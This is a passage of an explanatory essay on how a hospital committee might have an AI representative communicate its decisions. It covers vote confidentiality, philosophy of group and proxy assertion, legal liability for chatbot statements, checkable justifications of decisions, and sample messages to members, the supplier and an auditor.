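These two positions mostly concern different audiences, so they conflict less than they seem to. The bargaining argument is a reason to hide the votes from the supplier, and perhaps from its competitors, but not from the committee's own members or from an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. The argument about frank discussion applies inside the hospital, but it concerns who said what more than how many voted each way.

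### What happened when institutions opened their records

The US Federal Reserve provides a natural experiment on how publicity affects dissent. Staff had long taped the meetings of its interest-rate committee to help them write the minutes, but most members did not know until 1993 that transcripts survived. The Fed then began publishing the transcripts with a delay of about five years. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), the political economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared what members said before and after the change, and found that they became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair's interest-rate proposals.

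A later study, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), also found a benefit. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse the language of 149 meetings and compared how newer and longer-serving members changed, assuming that newer members cared more about their reputations. Newer members came better prepared, with more data and a wider range of topics, but they also conformed more when the committee discussed policy. A measure of members' influence on the discussion suggested that the gain from preparation was larger than the loss from conformity.

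The Fed already published its members' votes before 1993, so these studies are about releasing a record of the debate. They give the hospital committee a reason to be careful with transcripts and named comments, but offer little evidence on the effect of publishing vote totals.

Courts show how revealing individual votes can expose the voters to pressure. The US Supreme Court publishes signed dissents, while the Court of Justice of the European Union issues one judgment and keeps its votes secret. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that judges on an international court cannot be fully independent if they face reappointment and outsiders can see how each of them voted. EU judges serve renewable six-year terms, and secrecy protects them from governments that dislike their votes. The European Court of Human Rights publishes dissents, but since 2010 its judges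 have served a single nine-year term.

Such courts differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of publishing dissents. The argument still applies to a hospital whose chief executive appoints the committee and can decline to reappoint its members. Named votes would expose those members to more pressure than anonymous votes would.

Visible splits can also weaken a decision. Hitt found that district courts follow the Supreme Court's paradoxical precedents, in which different majorities supported the reasons and the outcome, less often than its other precedents. The finding fits two readings. Learned Hand would have seen a loss of authority, while a supporter of openness could answer that the lower courts were right to rely less on such rulings.

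Scientific panels often report how much their members agree without saying who disagreed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors to rate the evidence and the level of agreement separately, and to use fixed terms for probabilities, such as "very likely" for at least 90 per cent. A 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues tested these terms on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, and adding the numbers beside the words reduced the misunderstanding. A committee that decides to disclose a division should therefore write "4 to 3" rather than a word such as "narrowly".

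None of these institutions shows how people react when a decision goes against them, but *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this with 181 people in the United States. Participants voted on three workplace policies, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and the researchers always told them the group had decided against them. About half first saw a display that placed other people along a line by their predicted support and let participants hear recordings of those people's experiences. Separately, about half had given an AI interviewer their own views a week earlier.

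Among people who had not given an interview, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It had no clear effect on which policies they supported. Trust rose much less, by about 0.18 standard deviations, among those who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. Committee members are more like the interviewed participants, since they too have explained their views before seeing the result.

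The experiment also shows why trust is a poor test of honesty. Fulay and colleagues chose the people in the display so that their average support matched the outcome each participant was about to see, and participants trusted the process more after seeing that display. A committee could raise trust in the same way by choosing which dissenting comments to show, so someone outside the committee needs to be able to check what it discloses.

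### Whose statement it is

When the representative writes to the supplier, it is not obvious who has made the statement. Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, studies cases in which one person or group asserts something through another, as Barack Obama did in 2017 when his spokesperson denied that his White House had ordered surveillance of any US citizen. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in *Group Assertion* (2018), argues that a group can assert something in this way even if none of its members does. A spokesperson's statement counts as the group's if three conditions hold:

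- The spokesperson reasonably intends to convey it.
- It falls within a subject on which the spokesperson has authority to speak.
- The spokesperson makes it by using that authority, and not as a private person.

Lackey describes a tobacco company that tells its spokesperson to say smoking is safe, whatever the question. A journalist asks about a disease nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson says smoking does not cause it. According to Lackey, the company has asserted this. An AI representative that answers unforeseen questions could commit the hospital committee in the same way, unless the committee limits it to positions already on record.

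Lackey also distinguishes a rogue spokesperson from a bad one. A rogue speaks outside the mandate or for private purposes, so the statement is the spokesperson's own. A bad spokesperson has the authority to speak but makes a mistake, so the statement is still the group's, and the group has to retract it. If the hospital's representative criticises the supplier's labour practices, it acts as a rogue. If it misreads the record and tells the supplier that the committee found the system inaccurate, it is a bad spokesperson, and the committee has to correct the statement.

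Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, would classify some of these mistakes differently. If a company's spokesperson ignores relevant information or carelessly departs from instructions, he attributes the statement to the spokesperson, who then owes compensation, though the company may still be liable for poor supervision. This works for a human spokesperson, who can apologise and pay, but an AI representative has no money of its own. Lackey's view therefore makes it clearer whom the supplier should hold to the statement.

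Applying either view to an AI is controversial, because both assume a spokesperson with intentions. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies leaves a responsibility gap, since every assertion or promise creates commitments to another person. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. The committee can meet this condition by resolving in advance to stand behind every statement that matches its record, and by naming someone to correct those that don't.

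A written mandate matters on most of these views. Garibay Garcia (2025) even argues in *Authority and group assertion* that authority to speak for the group is what all group assertions have in common, including those that members make together. The hospital's mandate should list the subjects the representative may discuss, the people it may write to, what it may say about votes, and whether it may accept an offer.

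Even a statement within the mandate can mislead. If the representative says "the committee believes the system is too expensive", many suppliers will assume, as Quinton would, that most members believe it, which is false. It is safer for the representative to say "the committee's position is that the hospital cannot afford the system", especially with a note on how the committee reaches its positions.

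### Who answers when the statement is false

Suppose the representative tells the supplier that the committee was unanimous. No member said so, the secretary who runs the system did not write the email, and the developer has never heard of the hospital. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) uses the 1987 sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* to show how responsibility can disappear in this way. Almost 200 people died, and an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

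List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that people can bear responsibility for what an AI system does if they operate it knowingly and willingly, authorise its use, or design it. At the hospital, the secretary operates the system, the committee and the hospital's management authorise its use, and the developer designed it. But their shares of the blame may add up to less than a person would bear for the same act. List would therefore permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system itself is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on the responsibility in full. To prevent anyone from escaping blame by saying that "the algorithm did it", he suggests that the owners or operators of a system that is not fit to be held responsible could be strictly liable (liable for any harm it causes, even if they were not at fault).

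The person who takes on this responsibility needs access to the relevant information and control over the choice, which are among List's conditions for holding anyone responsible. A secretary who sees the representative's emails only after the supplier does has little control over them. The hospital should give the secretary the committee's record and the power to hold back a message, at least when it includes something new about the committee's position.

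Courts have rejected attempts to blame the chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the bot was a separate legal entity and lost, as Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) recounts. In Germany, a company's chatbot falsely described the company's two managing directors, both doctors, as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held them responsible and ruled that the chatbot was not a third party, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

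English law seems likely to reach similar results. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a non-binding statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee. But a person or organisation can be liable for an AI system's words if it adopted them, authorised them or presented them as its own, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

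A limit on the representative's powers may not protect the hospital if the supplier doesn't know about it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes the actual authority a business gives its chatbot from the apparent authority customers can reasonably infer from how the business presents it. If the representative writes from a hospital address under the title "procurement representative", a supplier might reasonably think the representative can accept an offer. The hospital should therefore tell the supplier what the representative may and may not do.

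### Keeping votes secret without lying about them

Confidentiality allows the representative to stay silent about the votes, but not to make false statements about them. "All our members agreed" is false. "The committee was clear that the price is too high" avoids the word "all" but leaves the same impression. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, separates lying from misleading by arguing that a group asserts only what it explicitly presents as true. On this view, the second statement might be misleading rather than a lie, depending on what "clear" means. The supplier would be misinformed either way, so the hospital should forbid both.

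The representative can decline to say how the members voted, but only if it always declines. If it declined only when the members disagreed, every refusal would reveal a split. So it has to give the same answer after a 7 to 0 vote as after a 4 to 3 vote: "The committee does not disclose how its members voted, whatever the result." This means the hospital can't use a unanimous decision to impress a supplier.

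If the representative warned the supplier about overridden majorities only when the committee had overridden one, the warning would reveal the override. If every letter includes the warning, the supplier learns that a stated reason may be a minority view, but not whether the reason in their letter is one.

A harder case arises when silence would cause someone to act against their interests. Suppose the accuracy and cost majorities had both been 4 to 3, and the committee's second tie-breaking rule had led it to call the system inaccurate. The supplier might spend a year on a new clinical trial when a discount would have been enough. The standard warning may not prevent this. The representative could ask the members for permission to say that a revised price would also lead the committee to reconsider, which would help the supplier without revealing a vote.

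Some legal duties override any promise of confidentiality. A public hospital may have to give unsuccessful bidders its reasons or release records on request, and a court can order it to hand records over. The committee should tell its members this before they vote, because a member who expected permanent secrecy has reason to feel deceived when a record is released.

### Justifications that others can check

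A language model can write a persuasive defence of almost any result, including the wrong one. Boixel and Endriss developed a program that produces justifications others can check. They define a justification as a set of general principles that the audience should find acceptable, plus an explanation of how those principles force the result in the case at hand. The explanation can't contain unnecessary steps, and the principles must be consistent, meaning that at least one voting rule satisfies them all.

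In their example, one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c* and the other *b*, *a*, *c*. Both prefer *a* to *c*, so *c* should not win. Swapping the two voters has the same effect as swapping *a* and *b*. So if the rule treats voters equally and options equally, *a* and *b* must both win or both lose. Some option has to win, so *a* and *b* tie.

To find such an argument, the program assumes the result was different and searches for a smallest set of applications of the principles that rules this out. The search is demanding, but *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, Boixel and Endriss, 2022) describes a method fast enough for some decisions of practical interest. Later papers on other kinds of vote include *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) and *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026).

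This work concerns elections, but the same idea can justify the hospital's position. Three principles are enough:

1. The committee's position must answer all three questions and obey the purchasing rule.
2. The committee keeps every majority view that the first principle allows.
3. If it can restore consistency by giving up one majority view, it gives up the one with the smallest margin.

Giving up any one of the three majorities would satisfy the purchasing rule. The majority on affordability has the smallest margin, so these principles require the position the committee adopted.

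Boixel and Endriss prove that the same set of principles can never justify two different results from the same votes, but different sets can. If the hospital replaced its second and third principles with one requiring the decision to follow from the majority view on each criterion, it could give an equally valid justification for buying the system. The proof therefore protects the supplier only if the committee chose its principles before it saw the votes. An auditor should check when the committee adopted its principles before checking the logic.

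### Three messages from the hospital

The committee in these drafts adopted the distance-based procedure and its tie-breaking rule before anyone voted. The members receive their message first:

> The committee's position is that the system is accurate, that the hospital cannot afford it at the price offered, and that the hospital will not buy it. You voted 5 to 2 that it is accurate, 4 to 3 that it is affordable, and 5 to 2 against buying it. These majorities conflict with the purchasing rule, so our procedure overrides the smallest one, on affordability. Four of you therefore disagree with the committee's position on that point. The premise-based procedure would have led to a purchase. You can report any error in your recorded judgments until noon tomorrow. You may also add your reasons to the confidential record, with or without your name. The reply to the supplier will not mention votes.

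The members receive the totals because the representative speaks in their name, and four of them would not otherwise know that it is about to contradict a majority they belong to. They also learn that another procedure would have reversed the decision, so they can judge whether to keep this one for future purchases. The message leaves out names because colleagues might pressure the members whose votes were decisive. Each member can compare the message with their own vote and may catch a recording error that the software cannot. The deadline lets members correct such an error, but it does not reopen the vote.

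The supplier receives a shorter message:

> The committee's position is that the system is accurate but the hospital cannot afford it at the price offered. The hospital will not buy it on these terms. The committee combines its members' votes under a published rule, so a reason it gives may differ from the view of most members. It does not disclose votes, whatever the result. An AI system wrote this message. It can explain the committee's recorded positions and receive revised offers, but it cannot accept an offer. The committee's secretary is responsible for this message and can correct it.

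This message gives the supplier the decision, the official reason and a warning not to read too much into that reason. It withholds the votes because the supplier could use them to work out how small a discount it needs to offer. The reason is still useful to the supplier, because a lower price that satisfied even one of the members who object to the cost would change the result. The last three sentences state the representative's mandate and name the person responsible for it. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that liability is more likely when an organisation presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. The hospital does so here, so the secretary should check the wording before the message goes out.

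The auditor receives the full record:

> The attached file contains the exact propositions, the purchasing rule, the procedure with the date the committee adopted it, and the seven judgment sets without names. Two members would buy, three object only to the cost, and two object only to the accuracy. The total distances of the four possible positions are 8 (adopted), 10, 10 and 11. The committee overrode a 4 to 3 majority for "affordable". The premise-based procedure would have led to a purchase, and a direct vote to a refusal. If one member who objects to the cost accepted the price, the committee's procedure would lead to a purchase. The file also includes dissenters' reasons, every draft, and all messages to the supplier. The secretary holds the members' names separately.

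The auditor needs all this to recalculate the result and to check that the supplier's message matches the record. The drafts and messages serve the same purpose as the "ethical black box" that List describes, a device Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed to record an AI system's internal data, as a flight recorder does on an aircraft. Names stay in a separate file because the auditor does not need them to check the arithmetic. If the auditor suspects that a member has a financial interest in a competing supplier, the secretary can release that member's name and vote, and should tell the member.
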